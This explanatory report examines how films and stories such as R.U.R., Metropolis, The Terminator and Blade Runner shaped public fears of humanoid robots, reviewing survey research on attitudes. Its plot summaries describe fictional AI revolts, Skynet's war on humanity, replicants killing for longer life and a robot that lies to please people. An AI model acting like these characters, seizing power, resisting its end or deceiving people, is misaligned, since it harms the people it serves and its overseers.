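# How science fiction such as Terminator and Blade Runner shaped public fears about humanoid robots and their appearance

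## What does it mean to say that films shaped fears of humanoid robots?

A humanoid robot is a machine with a roughly human body, including a head, a trunk, arms and usually legs. Writers and film-makers showed such machines to the public long before engineers could build a useful one. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Two American films, *Blade Runner* (1982) and *The Terminator* (1984), are still common points of reference. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) mention in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* that people inside and outside the laboratory ask them whether they have seen *The Terminator*.

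Few people have much experience of real robots to compare with these images. *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) reports an online survey of 433 people, of whom only 46 had ever had contact with a social robot, meaning one built to communicate with people. On average, respondents remembered nine robots from a list of 25 in film and television. The films may have made people afraid, but that conclusion leaves open what exactly people fear and how a film could have caused it.

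### Robots, humanoid robots and androids

The International Organization for Standardization's draft revision of *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles things or positions them. Autonomy means performing a task based on the machine's own state and sensor readings, without human intervention, so a remote-controlled arm counts only as a "robotic device". The draft defines a humanoid robot as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human.

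That wording covers both a metal figure with a camera for a face and a silicone double of a living person, and people may react to the two differently. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, adopts a more precise distinction from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. An android imitates human appearance as realistically as possible, while a humanoid robot has the basic human shape but is easy to recognize as a machine, for instance from its artificial surface. By these definitions, C-3PO from *Star Wars* is a humanoid robot and Data from *Star Trek* is an android.

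For most of their length, the two most famous films, *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*, don't show a humanoid robot in the strict sense. The machine in *The Terminator* is an android as long as living tissue covers its metal endoskeleton, and becomes a humanoid robot once the tissue has burned away. The replicants of *Blade Runner* are manufactured biological lookalikes of humans, which would hardly count as mechanisms under ISO's definition.

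### Four reactions that go by the name of fear

"Fear of robots" can mean fear of being hit, crushed or shot by one. It can also mean fear of being replaced or ruled by machines, which concerns jobs and power and can arise without a robot present. Unease at a robot's appearance is a separate reaction, since a person may feel it while believing the robot is perfectly safe. Exaggerated expectations of what robots can do are not a fear, but they affect these fears, because people worry about a robot revolt only if they think robots are capable of one.

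Questionnaires can separate some of these. Horstmann and Krämer asked people how far they agreed with statements drawn from common film plots ("Robots will try to free themselves from humans") and, separately, with statements of anxiety ("I don't know why, but humanoid robots scare me"). Respondents who knew more villainous film robots were more likely to expect robots to become a threat. An increase of one standard deviation in knowledge of villains went with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in expected threat. Knowledge of villains did not significantly predict general anxiety about humanoid robots (standardised coefficient 0.08). People with more experience of robots, most of it from fiction and news reports, also credited real robots with greater skills. These relationships are modest, and all the predictors together explained under 6% of the variation in expected threat. Still,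 they suggest that film villains may change what people expect robots to do without changing how they feel about them.

Measuring unease at appearance requires other methods. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, participants rated how eerie various figures looked and could press the spacebar to end an encounter. The researchers counted how often people pressed it because the figure had unnerved them. Someone could press it often for that reason without having any opinion about robots taking jobs.

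### From the screen to the real machine

For the causal half of the claim to hold, the stories must have a certain content, audiences must take it in, it must change their attitudes, and the changed attitudes must carry over to actual robots. Each step needs its own kind of evidence. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research on the social influence of fictional robots and AI, covers much of the existing evidence.

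Science fiction portrays artificial intelligence in more varied ways than the phrase "killer robot films" implies. Pintér describes a study by Osawa and colleagues, who catalogued 115 artificial intelligences in science fiction and sorted them into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers and infrastructure. Anyone who claims that films shaped public fear has to specify which films and show that people watched them.

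People can also associate robots with films without believing what the films show. When Brondi and colleagues asked 422 young Italians what the word "robot" brought to mind, 14.9% wrote "film" and 4% wrote "science fiction". Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain on new technologies such as stem cells and genetically modified crops. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke or a metaphor, and seldom as a source of fact. Appel and colleagues cite laboratory work on reading which found that people use information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from stories with everyday settings.

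To show that a film changed attitudes, a researcher needs to know what viewers thought beforehand, or what similar people who never saw the film think. Some studies omit this information. Kumar and Rukmini had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article, after which nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Pintér points out that the study does not report the students' views before they started. The figure could reflect the films or what the students already thought.

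The opinions people give about "robots" on a questionnaire may change after they meet one. Bruckenberger and colleagues interviewed people who encountered a real robot in the street, and found that they adjusted their earlier expectations and fears to fit the experience.

### How a story might act on its audience

Media researchers have proposed several ways films could shape attitudes to robots, not all of which lead to fear. The best known is cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in 1976 to describe the effects of television. It holds that long exposure to repeated images makes people see the world as the media show it. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) applies the theory to robots and cites the finding that, where television over-represented Latino characters as criminals, heavier viewers judged Latinos more unfavourably in that respect. The theory predicts that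 people who see threatening robots on screen more often will be more afraid of robots, especially if they have never dealt with a real one. It also predicts that watching friendly robots will have the opposite effect.

Narrative transportation is a viewer's absorption in a single story. People who are deep in a plot lose distance from it, and researchers often attribute the persuasive power of stories to this state. Appel and colleagues add that a new technology is disconcerting partly because people have no settled idea of it and cannot see how it relates to their own lives. A film addresses both problems by showing what the technology does in a sequence of events that makes sense, and by letting viewers spend an hour and a half with it. If so, a robot film should leave people with a clearer concept of humanoid robots and more willing to use one. The researchers tested this idea with *Robot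 & Frank*, a gentle film about an ageing jewel thief and his household robot. The choice of film matters because a viewer could come away from *The Terminator* with an equally clear concept of humanoid robots and no wish to go near one.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which suggests what the problem is and how to judge it. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) told some Americans that AI could solve many of the world's problems and told others that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants also saw pictures of a Terminator and of Ultron, the robot villain of a Marvel film. The pictures made no reliable difference by themselves, but support for AI was lowest among participants who saw them with the warning. This suggests that a frightening image affects people's views only when it comes with a statement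 of what to conclude from it.

Priming is a narrower effect, in which a cue brings to mind something already in memory, and this influences the next judgement. In Banks's example, someone has seen many silver, humanlike robots on screen, and the robots are usually violent, so "silver", "humanoid" and "violent" become linked in that person's idea of a robot. On meeting a real silver humanoid that is doing nothing alarming, the person may still expect violence because its colour and shape bring violence to mind. Banks's survey of 410 Americans gave this account limited support, since the film robots that people could recall had little to do with the content of their idea of a robot.

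If films prime people's fears, the effect should be brief and depend on what a person has watched before. Young and Carpenter tested for priming in opinions about autonomous weapons by asking half of a sample of 1,000 Americans about their film viewing first and the other half afterwards. They report in Good Authority that the order made no significant difference across the whole sample, but being asked about films first strengthened opposition among people who had seen a great deal of science fiction.

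### When more viewing should mean less fear

Contact theory comes from the study of prejudice. Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between members of different groups can reduce hostility. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes extended the idea to people whom viewers meet only on screen, which they called parasocial contact. In three studies, two of them on television programmes featuring gay men, such viewing was associated with lower prejudice. Riek and colleagues treat robots as an out-group and apply the same reasoning, that more exposure to robots, even fictional ones, goes with a more positive attitude towards them.

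Cultivation theory predicts that someone who has seen *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* will be more afraid of robots than someone who has seen none of them. Contact theory, in the simple form that Riek and colleagues use, predicts that they will be less afraid.

The two theories conflict less when the quality of the contact is considered. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas, Bessarabova and Massey, 2020) combined 79 cases with 21,857 participants. Positive contact through media was associated with less prejudice (a correlation of −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one), and negative contact with more (0.31). If a murderous robot counts as negative contact, both theories predict the same result and a survey cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ only if familiarity with villains also makes people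 more comfortable, so a useful study has to record which films people saw as well as how many. Even then, the analogy with prejudice against a human group is loose, because that prejudice misjudges real people. A film robot is invented, usually with a human actor inside it or providing the voice, and wariness of a heavy machine may be quite sensible.

### Measuring the fear

The Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale (NARS) is one of two questionnaires that recur in this research. Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues explain that it grew out of people's free descriptions of what made them anxious about robots. The full version has 14 statements: six about dealing with robots, five about their influence on society and three about robots with emotions. *The persuasive power of robot touch* gives a typical item: "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot". Respondents rate their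 agreement from 1 to 5, and researchers reverse the scores for favourable statements before adding them all up. Totals run from 14 to 70, and a higher score means a more negative attitude. Riek and colleagues used an 11-item version with totals from 11 to 55, so raw scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The scale for fear of autonomous robots and AI (FARAI) is shorter and more direct. Respondents rate their fear of four things from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid), and the ratings are averaged. *From Locus of Control to Fear* quotes one of the four as "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions". The others are robots replacing workers, artificial intelligence itself, and people trusting AI to do work.

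Neither questionnaire has an item about what a robot looks like. A study that reports a link between films and NARS or FARAI scores therefore provides evidence about attitudes to robots in general, but very little about reactions to faces, skin or metal skulls. FARAI also covers both robots and software that has no body, and NARS combines nervousness in a robot's presence with worries about the future of society, so two people can get the same total for different reasons.

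### Which came first?

If a survey finds that people who have seen more robot films have lower NARS scores, the films may have reassured them. But they may just as well have watched the films because they already liked robots, or an interest in technology may have led them both to watch the films and to like robots. Riek and colleagues raise this last possibility about their own respondents. The opposite correlation would be just as hard to interpret, since people who are anxious about robots may be drawn to films about them.

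In Horstmann and Krämer's study, respondents who knew more friendly film robots had less general anxiety about humanoid robots, with a coefficient of −0.16. When the researchers controlled for enthusiasm for technology and confidence in handling it, the coefficient shrank to −0.11 and was no longer significant at the usual threshold. Enthusiasm for technology had a much stronger link with low anxiety, at −0.32. Part of the apparent influence of friendly film robots was probably due to respondents' enthusiasm for technology.

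Random assignment solves the problem of order because the researcher decides who sees which film, but it limits the scale of a study. Appel and colleagues had 56 participants, who each watched one film and answered questions again two weeks later. This is a fair test of a single story's effect, but it cannot test cultivation, which is a theory about years of viewing.

Pintér's review similarly concludes that science fiction serves as a shared frame of reference for thinking about robots and AI, but that its effect on lay people is neither linear nor uniform. One example is the survey by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. By Pintér's account, watching science fiction did not in itself predict support for AI. Viewers supported AI more if they also followed technology news, and less if they often talked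 about technology. The review is narrative and does not pool the results into a single estimate, and many of its studies ask about AI in general, not humanoid robots in particular. Pintér found few experiments that directly measured how watching science fiction changes attitudes, and no studies of its long-term effects.

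## What did the stories show, from R.U.R. to Terminator and Blade Runner?

The threat in these stories changed a good deal over the years. Writers and directors kept altering the artificial human's body, its motives and who was to blame for the disaster, and the metal killer with red eyes arrived fairly late.

### Artificial people made of flesh

*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) traces the idea of a manufactured human back through the golem, a clay figure of Prague legend that came to life as a useful but destructive helper. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) joined the idea to the dangers of science. Victor Frankenstein chooses beautiful features for his creature and builds its limbs in proportion, but he is appalled when it opens one dull yellow eye. Its yellow skin hardly covers the muscles and arteries underneath. Victor runs away, though the creature has only breathed and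 moved. Nearly everyone else who sees it also recoils, and only a blind man receives it kindly. The creature starts killing after these rejections.

Karel Čapek kept the artificial flesh in *R.U.R.* but made it pleasant to look at. The English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), opens in an island factory. Its staff mix a chemical substitute for living matter in troughs, enough for a thousand robots at a time, prepare livers and brains in vats, and weave nerves and veins in a spinning mill. The robots feel almost no pain, last about twenty years at most, and cost $150 each, including clothes. Čapek's brother Josef coined the word *robot* from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or servitude, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

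In the first act of *R.U.R.*, Helena Glory, who has come to campaign for the robots' rights, meets a typist called Sulla and refuses to believe that she is a robot. Domin, the general manager, offers to prove it by having Sulla cut open. When his fellow managers walk in, Helena makes the opposite mistake, taking them for robots and offering to help them. The stage directions give most of the robots expressionless faces and mechanical movements, but Sulla is an exception. Čapek plays both mistakes for comedy, whereas in *Blade Runner*, sixty years later, the same confusion can be fatal.

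By the second act the robots have turned on their makers. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and they have printed handbills ordering robots to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work. Čapek gives audiences as much reason to fear generals, shareholders and well-meaning reformers as robots. Governments had bought robots as soldiers, and robot troops had killed 700,000 civilians in one war, apparently on their commander's orders. Universities had asked for limits on production because people had stopped having children, but the shareholders refused and manufacturers kept ordering more. The company's physiologist, Dr Gall, had made a few hundred robots more sensitive because Helena wanted them to be more like people. The leaders of the revolt come from this group, including Radius, who tells her, "I want to be master over people."

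*R.U.R.* ends more gently than its reputation suggests. The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. He discovers that two of the altered robots love each other, and they become a new Adam and Eve. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, points out that the translator of the English version removed a robot called Damon, whom she considers central to the play's themes.

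Within fifteen years of *R.U.R.*, the public still associated robots with revolt but had come to imagine them as machines. Čapek protested in a 1935 newspaper column, later published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996), after reading that a Moscow studio had made a film in which mechanical robots trample the world. He wrote that his own robots came from chemistry and had no sheet metal or cogwheels in them. He refused all responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in a machine, which he thought either overrated mechanics or insulted life. But he conceded defeat, because he thought the world wanted mechanical robots and believed in machines more than in life.

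### A metal body with a borrowed face

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the robot does harm only after it is made to look human. An inventor named Rotwang shows the ruler of a great city a figure that is plainly a metal machine. It rises from its throne, walks forward and holds out a hand. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Rotwang's Maschinenmensch (Machine-Man)* recounts that Rotwang then follows the ruler's instructions and gives it the likeness of Maria, a young woman whom the workers trust. The false Maria talks the workers into wrecking the machines that keep the city running, and the damage floods their own homes. When they burn her at the stake, her human appearance vanishes and the metal returns.

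In this report's terms, Lang's machine starts as a humanoid robot, becomes an android and ends as a humanoid robot again. It is dangerous as an android because people believe it is Maria.

The sculptor Walter Schulze-Mittendorff made the robot Maria for *Metropolis* (1927). Science Museum Group's *Replica of 'Maria' Robot from Fritz Lang's 1927 Film* calls her the first blockbuster robot and compares her look to the golden mask of Tutankhamun, whose tomb archaeologists had discovered five years earlier. The original has disappeared, but the museum of the Cinémathèque française has a copy by Schulze-Mittendorff. Stan Winston, the effects artist behind the machines of the *Terminator* films, also worked on the female machine in *Terminator 3* (2003). He told the American Society of Cinematographers that his team changed direction whenever their drawings started to look like *Metropolis*.

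### Asimov's objection to the revolt

By the 1930s the robot revolt was a formula, and Isaac Asimov, then a young science fiction reader, was tired of it. In passages Clarke quotes, he complains that the stories always had robots that were "created and destroyed their creator", a "dull hundred-times-told tale" that he attributed to the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum. He used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the expectation that an artificial being will turn on its maker.

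Asimov had two arguments against it. The first was that knowledge has its dangers, but people should not respond by retreating from it. The second was that people who make dangerous things normally think about how to make them safer, and he saw no reason why robot makers would not do the same. In a passage that Aberystwyth University reproduces, he points out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves.

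His own robot stories began in 1940 with "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid who snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor. With the editor John W. Campbell he then worked out the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in "Runaround" (1942):

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
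3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The laws are ranked, and a robot must follow the higher one when two conflict. It must refuse an order to kill a person because the First Law outranks the Second. It generally has to obey an order to take itself apart because the Second outranks the Third. It cannot injure a person even in self-defence. Asimov imagined engineers building the laws into the circuits of a robot's brain, so that the robot would be physically unable to break them.

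Asimov admitted he was relieved that his laws were ambiguous enough to keep supplying him with plots. Clarke describes many of them. In one, a robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it and ruins an experiment, because the robot is much stronger than a person. In another, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because hurting them with the truth would break the First Law. In a late novel, Asimov raises the possibility that a robot could kill people without breaking a law if its designer gave it a definition of "human being" narrow enough to exclude them. Robots are still dangerous in these stories, but the danger comes from wording and design and doesn't require a robot to hate anyone.

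Asimov's complaint was fairer to the magazine stories he grew up on than to *R.U.R.* He wrote that his robots were machines designed by engineers, "not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". Old Rossum, the inventor in Čapek's play, fits the description of a blasphemer, since he wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. But his experiments were useless for industry, and it was young Rossum, an engineer, who stripped the human body down to what work required. Dr Gall was even giving the robots pain nerves so that they would stop damaging themselves. This safeguard was very close to Asimov's hilts and safety valves, but its purpose was to protect the company's property.

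Asimov's version also reached people who went on to build robots. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov and later invited Asimov to write the foreword to a robotics manual.

### The skeleton in the fire

James Cameron had an image of the Terminator before he had a story. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he recalls being ill with a fever in a cheap Rome guesthouse in 1981 and dreaming of a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire. He drew it on the hotel's stationery, cut in half at the waist and dragging itself across a tiled floor with a kitchen knife. In a second drawing, it threatened a woman who was crawling away. The film's ending matches these drawings almost exactly, except that the Terminator has no knife. Looper's *The Terminator Was Inspired By James Cameron's Vivid Dream* adds that Cameron understood,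 within the dream, that the fire had burned off the skeleton's skin, so the machine's human disguise was part of the idea from the start.

In 2029, a military computer system called Skynet, which started a nuclear war, is losing to the human survivors. It sends a machine disguised as a human back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to their leader. The survivors send a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese explains that earlier models were easy to spot because they had rubber skin, but the new ones sweat and have bad breath. People in 2029 keep dogs to detect them.

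Cameron first imagined a "physically nondescript" assassin, sinister only because of his blank expression, and had the actor Lance Henriksen in mind. Then he had lunch with Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was being considered for the part of Reese. Schwarzenegger's strong face impressed him more than his physique, and he pictured him as a human tank. With this casting, audiences had to fear a killer who stood out everywhere he went instead of one who could be anyone in a crowd.

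Cameron and Winston reveal the machine in stages. For much of the film, viewers see a large man who takes gunshots without slowing down. About halfway through, he opens his forearm to repair the metal rods inside. He cuts out a damaged eye, exposing a glowing red light, and puts on dark glasses. More of his face comes away as the chase continues. Finally, a petrol tanker explodes, and the bare endoskeleton climbs out of the wreckage.

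Tom Woodruff Jr., who worked on the effects with Winston, describes in Wixson's *Stan Winston Week* (2014) how the team made this believable. Most earlier film robots had been people in suits, but a suit would not have worked here, because the machine had to look as though it could fit inside Schwarzenegger's body. The crew made the damaged face by setting chrome-coated plastic into foam shaped like torn flesh. They made the forearm by casting Schwarzenegger's arm, hollowing out the cast and filling it with moving parts, and a woman small enough to get her hand inside twitched the fingers. Cameron and Winston searched junkyards for pieces of machinery, which the sculptors worked into the endoskeleton. Winston then airbrushed the metal blue, brown and gold, like an overheated motorcycle exhaust. Cameron remembers several versions of the endoskeleton, including one to blow up, one made of rubber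 to crush, and a head and torso that a puppeteer wore on his back.

The endoskeleton is frightening largely because it looks like a human skeleton, which people associated with death long before anyone built a robot. It needs teeth only for its disguise, but once the lips have burned away, they fix the face in a grin. Its eyes are two points of red light where a skull would have empty sockets, and they follow Sarah around the factory. Cameron also shows some scenes through the machine's eyes, as a red picture overlaid with lines of text, so viewers know it is analyzing the people it sees.

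Reese warns Sarah that the Terminator "can't be reasoned with", feels no pity, remorse or fear, and will never stop. Unlike Radius, who hates people and wants to rule them, it wants nothing for itself. Korać (2024), in *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?*, studied nine films about intelligent machines and found this moral indifference in all of them. He also suggests that a killer who passes for human encourages paranoia that the machines are already among us. Cameron sees as much of Michael Myers, the masked murderer of *Halloween*, in the Terminator as of the android gunslinger in *Westworld* (1973) or Roy Batty in *Blade Runner*. That helps to explain why the machine, like a slasher-film killer, keeps getting up after it ought to be dead.

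Part of the fear also came from the period in which the film was made. Cameron thought nuclear war was possible, even likely, and felt that the people around him were deluded to carry on as if the threat did not exist. In the film, Skynet decides to exterminate humanity, but it has no face or body. Poster artists and those who came after them could instead draw its weapon, the humanoid machine.

### The same face as protector

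In the second half of Cameron's first outline for *The Terminator*, after the heroes destroy the metal endoskeleton, Skynet sends a liquid robot so powerful that even Skynet is afraid to use it. Cameron dropped the idea and revived it for *Terminator 2* (1991). In *The Tin Man Gets His Heart*, an oral history of the sequel, he and his co-writer William Wisher say they first considered a fight between two Schwarzeneggers, one from each side. Wisher found that boring, so they set Schwarzenegger's character against the liquid robot, which they named the T-1000.

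The T-1000 can copy people and flow through gaps. It spends most of the film as a slim police officer, who, Wisher explains, can go anywhere without anyone questioning him. The disguise brings back the inconspicuous infiltrator that Cameron had given up when he cast Schwarzenegger. The T-1000 also lacks the difference between surface and interior on which the first film depended. Bullets leave silvery craters that close again, with no skull or red eye underneath. It also takes the shape of the foster mother of Sarah's son, John, and talks to him kindly on the telephone.

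By Cameron's count, only 42 shots in *Terminator 2* use computer graphics. Winston's workshop made another 50 or 60 with physical models and make-up. John Rosengrant, one of Winston's supervisors, says in New Rising Media's *'Terminator 2' Pre-CGI Special Effects Explained By Film Crew* (2012) that the endoskeletons, the great achievement of the first film, were now the least of their problems.

In Terminator 2, Schwarzenegger plays the same model of machine that tried to kill Sarah in 1984, with the same face and the same skeleton. The survivors have captured and reprogrammed it to protect John, now a boy of ten. Schwarzenegger was worried when he read the script. "I don't kill anybody," he told Cameron, who answered that nobody would see it coming. When John discovers that the machine has to obey him, he makes it promise not to kill people, and from then on it shoots policemen in the legs.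 This very literal obedience resembles that of Asimov's robots. The machine gradually learns why people cry. At the end it asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel so that nobody can use the chip in its head to build another Skynet.

In the sequel, whether a machine with this face and skeleton is dangerous depends on who programmed it, so viewers can no longer judge it by its appearance. Cameron has said that the story was never really about machines. He made the villain a policeman partly because people, too, can lose all compassion, and he describes his subject as "our tendency to become machines". The film's best example is Sarah, who goes to the home of the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, shoots him in front of his family, and only just stops herself from killing him.

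It is hard to know how much of this audiences took away. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, Curtin believes that most viewers remember the apocalypse and the dangerous machines better than the machine that learned not to kill. That is plausible, but Curtin offers no audience data.

### The test for empathy

Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) takes place after a nuclear war that has killed most animals and driven many people to Mars, where the settlers have android servants. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter in San Francisco, has to kill six androids who have escaped to Earth. They look and sound like people. A bone marrow test can identify them, but it is slow, so Deckard uses the Voigt-Kampff test. He describes short scenarios, many involving cruelty to animals, while instruments measure the flush in the subject's cheek and small movements around the eye. An android can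 give the right answer, but its involuntary reaction comes too late or not at all.

Dick gives readers two reasons to distrust the test. Deckard's superior warns him that some psychiatric patients with flattened emotions might fail it, and the police would then kill a human being. Passing the test also doesn't show that someone is kind. Most of the androids are cold, and one cuts the legs off a spider to see whether it can walk with four. But Deckard also meets a human bounty hunter who enjoys killing androids and still passes the test. Deckard, meanwhile, begins to feel for some of the androids he is supposed to kill.

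Ridley Scott moved the story to Los Angeles for *Blade Runner* and replaced Dick's word "android" with "replicant". The film's look owes a lot to *Metropolis*, as the University of Wuppertal's *The visionary monumental film Metropolis* notes, but the replicants are closer to Čapek's robots. They are made of living tissue and work as slaves in the colonies off Earth. After a mutiny, the authorities banned them from Earth on pain of death, and the police call the killing "retirement".

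The replicants also have short lives. In Dick's novel, androids last about four years because their makers never solved the problem of renewing cells. Scott and his writers made the four-year limit deliberate. In the film, the designers expected replicants to develop emotions of their own, and made sure that they would die before this became a problem. Roy Batty, the leader of the escaped group, comes to Earth to ask his designer for more life, and kills him after learning that this is impossible. The scene is brutal, but anybody in the audience might share Batty's wish to live longer.

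The film's version of the test, spelled Voight-Kampff, is already becoming less effective when the story begins. Deckard usually needs twenty or thirty questions to identify a replicant. With Rachael, who works for the manufacturer, he needs more than a hundred. She believed she was human because the company had given her another woman's childhood memories. Scott added a short dream sequence to the 1992 Director's Cut, which led many viewers to suspect that Deckard is a replicant too.

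Scott's sympathy for the replicants becomes clearer as the killings go on. Deckard shoots Zhora, one of the escaped replicants, in the back while she runs through a shopping arcade in a transparent raincoat, and Scott films her death in slow motion. Batty grieves over the body of Pris, his companion. When Deckard is about to fall from a roof, Batty, who has good reason to let him fall, pulls him up. Batty then spends his last minute describing memories that will be lost when he dies.

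Korać, by contrast, argues that the replicants cannot be moral agents because they cannot empathise, and that they remain sophisticated machines beyond good and evil. This fits the premise of the test and suits Dick's androids quite well, but it is much harder to reconcile with the rescue on the roof, where the replicant shows mercy to the man sent to kill him. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, says the film raises the question of whether replicants are sentient, which is closer to what happens on screen.

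### Two fears that need different evidence

People often mention *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner* together, and both have a killer whom strangers mistake for a man. In *The Terminator*, the uncertainty ends when the skin comes off and reveals a metal machine. It is trying to kill Sarah, and viewers don't think she does wrong when she crushes it in a hydraulic press. The replicants in *Blade Runner* are flesh all the way through, so cutting one open wouldn't settle whether it was human.

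The mistakes also have different consequences. In *The Terminator*, someone who mistakes the machine for a man may be killed. That danger exists in *Blade Runner* too, where Batty's group k
ills several people, but the police can also make the opposite mistake and shoot a human being, as Dick had warned. Even when a test correctly identifies a replicant, killing it may be wrong if replicants have lives that matter to them. Helena Glory has much the same worry in *R.U.R.* when Domin offers to have Sulla cut open.

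*The Terminator* shows a body that is frightening to look at. People who dislike metal skulls and red eyes could plausibly have got some of that dislike from the film, or had it confirmed there. The replicants in *Blade Runner* are mostly good-looking, and apart from a faint glow in their eyes in some shots, nothing about them looks artificial. The film could make people suspicious of androids that pass for human, or sorry for them, but it gives very little reason to fear a humanoid robot that is obviously a machine.

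### Friendly robots, and a count of 115

Audiences also grew up with artificial humans they were meant to love. The Science Museum Group notes that the golden metal body of C-3PO, the anxious interpreter in *Star Wars* (1977), was strongly influenced by the robot in *Metropolis*. The earlier robot stood for seduction and ruin, but C-3PO is a comic figure with rounder eyes, a fussy voice and frequent complaints. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, who first appeared in Japanese comics in the early 1950s, is a robot child. A scientist builds him to replace his dead son, then rejects him because he cannot grow. Astro Boy becomes a hero who defends both humans and robots.

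Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is stronger and quicker than his human crewmates and mainly wants to become more like them. In one episode a court has to decide whether he is a person or the property of Starfleet, the service he works for. The question is the same as in *Blade Runner*, but the outcome is happier. The hero of Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008) is hardly humanoid, a rubbish compactor on caterpillar tracks who collects knick-knacks and falls in love. The film's villain is still a machine, a spaceship's autopilot with a single red eye.

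Korać chose his nine films partly because they were dystopian, so they cannot show how common dystopias are, but they are useful for comparing the forms that dangerous machines take. By his account, the villains of four of them, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix*, are computers or disembodied minds. Four others have lifelike androids, and *The Terminator* has both a computer and a body. In *The Invisible Boy* (1957), a supercomputer threatens to torture a child, and Robby, a bulky and obviously mechanical robot who has befriended the child, stops it.

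For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues asked seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers and critics to help choose 115 artificial intelligences from works published between 1912 and 2019, to avoid an arbitrary selection. Two experts scored each one on features such as consciousness, language, friendliness to people and how human it looked. The researchers then used a clustering method to group those with similar scores, and found four types.

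| Type | Number | What it is like | Example | Average friendliness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Humanlike in shape, conscious, good with language | Astro Boy | 0.84 |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious partner, often a vehicle or other equipment | HAL 9000 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, capable, often runs a facility | Skynet | 0.82 |
| Machine | 18 | Built for one task, inflexible, barely conscious | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

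None of the types is defined by being good or evil, and the differences in friendliness between them were not statistically significant. A type with a high average can still include a hostile machine such as Skynet, whose group averaged 0.82 for friendliness. Even so, the overall average is about 0.73, which would be strange if nearly all fictional machines were hostile.

We can't tell from this sample what cinema audiences saw. The experts looked for variety and originality, so they would include one unusual robot and pass over several imitations of it. They drew 93 of the 115 characters from novels and only seven from films, and almost half from works first published in Japan. Someone who learned about robots from American action films would have seen a more threatening set. But among the 46 humanlike characters, the group closest to the humanoid robots and androids this report covers,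 the most common job was housework.

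## Are people who watch more robot films more afraid of robots?

Most surveys that measure both viewing and attitudes do not show that people who watch the most science fiction are the most afraid of robots. We would expect that pattern if frightening films made viewers afraid. In two of the surveys, people who had seen or remembered more film robots felt better about real ones. A larger survey with a better sample found slightly more fear among frequent viewers, and others found no clear link. All the relationships are small. The results may not conflict, because the researchers measured such different things.

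### Film fans with better attitudes

Secret Cinema is a London event where people buy a ticket without knowing which film they will see, then explore sets from the film before the screening. In June 2010 the film was *Blade Runner*. Riek brought a robot that copied people's facial expressions, and 132 visitors filled in a questionnaire before they went in to see the robot. Riek and colleagues then recruited another 155 people online, through a university bulletin board, Facebook and word of mouth. All 287 completed the short version of the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) and marked which of twelve robot films they had seen.

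Respondents who had seen more of the films had lower NARS scores, meaning less negative attitudes toward robots, which is the opposite of what is popularly believed. The correlation was modest, at −0.281. Its square is about 0.08, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

The researchers chose twelve films, half showing robots favourably and half unfavourably. When they analysed all twelve together, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, which all have friendly robots, had an independent effect. People who had seen them had slightly better attitudes towards robots. Each effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.12 or 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in attitudes, and the result for *WALL-E* was right at the threshold of significance. *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Metropolis* had no significant effect in either direction,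 and nor did *Star Wars*, one of the favourable films.

This doesn't prove that *The Terminator* has no effect on its viewers. The researchers could only compare people who had seen it with people who hadn't, and the second group may have been small because the film is so famous. Many viewers had probably also seen the sequel, in which the same model of machine protects a child. When Banks later asked Americans how much sympathy they felt for the robot characters they remembered, the Terminator was among the characters that most often got the highest ratings, alongside WALL-E and C-3PO.

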